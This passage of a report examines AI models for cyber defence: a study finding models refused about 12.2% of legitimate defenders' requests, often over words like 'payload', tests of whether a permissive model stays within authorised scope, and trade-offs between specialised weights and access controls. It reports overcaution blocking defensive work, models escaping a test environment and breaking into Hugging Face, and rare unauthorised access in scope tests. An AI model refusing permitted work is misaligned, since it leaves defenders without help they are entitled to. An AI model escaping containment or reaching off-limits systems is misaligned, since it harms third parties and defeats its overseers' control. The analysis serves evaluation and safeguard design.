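*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a study from the data company Scale, gives a better idea of ordinary defensive work. It analysed 2,390 interactions from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request came from a legitimate defender. The models refused 12.2% outright, or about 290 requests, and some of their other answers were too vague to use.

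| Task | Refused (%) |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8 |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3 |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7 |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9 |
| Reading logs | 0 |

Specific words in the requests explain much of the pattern. Requests containing a term such as "exploit", "payload" or "bypass" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused, even when the task was plainly defensive. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* traced the same fault to safety training.

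Telling the models that a request was authorised made them more likely to refuse it. When the researchers removed phrases such as "I'm on the blue team" from requests that had been refused, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The starting rate is puzzling, since it should be near 100% for requests already refused. Perhaps most of them succeeded on a second attempt, which would mean that many refusals are partly due to chance. Campbell suggests that the models treat a claim of authorisation as a sign that the request is dangerous.

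This makes some sense, because any user can claim to be authorised, and attackers have every reason to do so. Campbell therefore recommends that the surrounding system supply authorisation as a separate signal. Conditional safety training could teach a model to act on such a signal, and vetted access applies the same idea before the conversation starts. The refusal rates may not hold for the newest models, and Campbell's summary doesn't name the models in the study.

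The 12.2% and OpenAI's figures cover different parts of the same work. Suppose a defensive team sends 1,000 requests, of which 20 are as advanced as those in OpenAI's test. At the published rates, switching from Daybreak Blue to Red would get answers to about 19 more of them. A team of professional attackers whose 1,000 requests included 600 advanced ones would get 558 more answers. The defensive team would gain little from specialised weights and would do better with a general model that doesn't refuse requests just because they contain the word "payload".

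Refusals can matter most during an emergency. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code. Infosecurity Magazine quoted Alex Goller of the security company Illumio as saying that Hugging Face's responders had been unable to use frontier models during the incident, a gap he thinks Daybreak Blue closes. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) also reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

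### Teaching a permissive model to stay within bounds

A model that rarely refuses needs some other limit on what it does. An approved tester may have permission to attack one server but not to touch the one beside it, and an agent working alone for hours can touch the second server without anyone asking it to. Checking the tester's identity does not prevent this.

OpenAI's announcement of its November model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, says the model was trained to find flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports the main test of whether it stays within scope, in which the model had a task to complete and could reach a vulnerable service that was off limits. It left that service alone in 99.93% of tests, and in every test when it was also given the safety instructions that OpenAI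 uses in deployment.

The remaining 0.07% is small in a laboratory test but would matter more in a popular product. At that rate, 100,000 similar tasks without the instructions would include about 70 unauthorised break-ins. The perfect score with the instructions doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero, because a limited number of tests can miss rare failures.

A second doubt is that the scope test may resemble the model's training. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which summarises other outlets' reporting, says that OpenAI trained the model on a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in. If the test resembles that simulation, the result shows good behaviour close to the training data but not how the model behaves in less familiar contexts. This is the reverse of the worry about inoculation, where unfamiliar contexts are the reassuring ones, but in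 both cases a score from one kind of context is weak evidence about behaviour in another.

The specialised training also improved the model's skills. On a test of attacks against a specified flaw in a remote target, GPT-6 Cyber succeeded 48.5% of the time, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber also beat the general GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks, including tasks that Astra attempted without refusing. Most ability tests count a refusal as a failure, so by looking only at tasks that Astra attempted, OpenAI could separate the effect of greater skill from that of fewer refusals.

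The model's strength makes a mistake more harmful. OpenAI's researchers used it to develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and Shao reports that 588 of them were previously unknown. OpenAI rates the model Critical for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, whereas it had rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High.

### Specialised weights, outside safeguards and identity checks

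Anthropic instead released one model under two levels of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1 with the stricter level and Claude Mythos 5.1 with the lighter one. Google similarly lets vetted defenders use its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails. Neither arrangement needs a second set of weights, so the developer doesn't have to retrain a specialist model for each new release or find out what it has forgotten.

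| Arrangement | What changes for the vetted user | What the developer has to maintain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access and Daybreak Blue | System-level safeguards come off | One model, two sets of safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber | The weights change | Two models, each with its own tests and safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | The safeguards become lighter | One model, two sets of safeguards |

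If a model has learned to refuse a request, removing the filter around it achieves almost nothing, as with the rise from 1.5% to 2.0% in OpenAI's own figures. For two versions that differ only in their safeguards to give very different answers, the model they share has to comply with the requests, and the public version's safeguards have to block them. If those safeguards fail, the public can reach a capable model that refuses little on its own. With separate weights, the general model that millions of people use can keep its trained refusals as a second barrier.

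The specialised copy has no such barrier, so its protection depends on controlling access to it. For the August release, OpenAI listed identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on approved uses and signed legal statements as safeguards. Individual users had to use hardware security keys from September. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added or strengthened monitoring for actions outside the user's authorisation, defences against stolen credentials, and checks that block some high-risk requests even from the most trusted customers.

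An identity check establishes who opened the account, but not what that person wants, whether a colleague has borrowed the login or whether today's target belongs to the client. Checking users is harder still when other companies resell access. Axios reports that OpenAI lets firms such as Cisco and IBM build the models into their own security products and services, so the person typing the request may be their customer rather than OpenAI's. With GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI recognised this difficulty and warned that it might limit the use of its more permissive models where it keeps no record of requests, particularly through other companies' platforms.

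Strict vetting has a downside for the people it leaves out. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The complaint is reasonable from defenders who need advanced help and can't get approval. It is a weaker argument for opening the specialised models to everyone, because those models are probably better at attacks than anything the attackers can download.

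Fine-tuning a whole copy makes most sense when the general model's refusals block the work, one group of users needs the same exception, and the developer can check who they are. Security research is one example. The approach scales badly beyond such cases because each combination of sensitive subjects would need its own model, which GRAM's removable modules are meant to avoid. Account checks also wouldn't apply to stolen weights. A thief who took GPT-5.6 Sol would still have to remove its refusals, but OpenAI has already done most of that work in GPT-5.6-Cyber.
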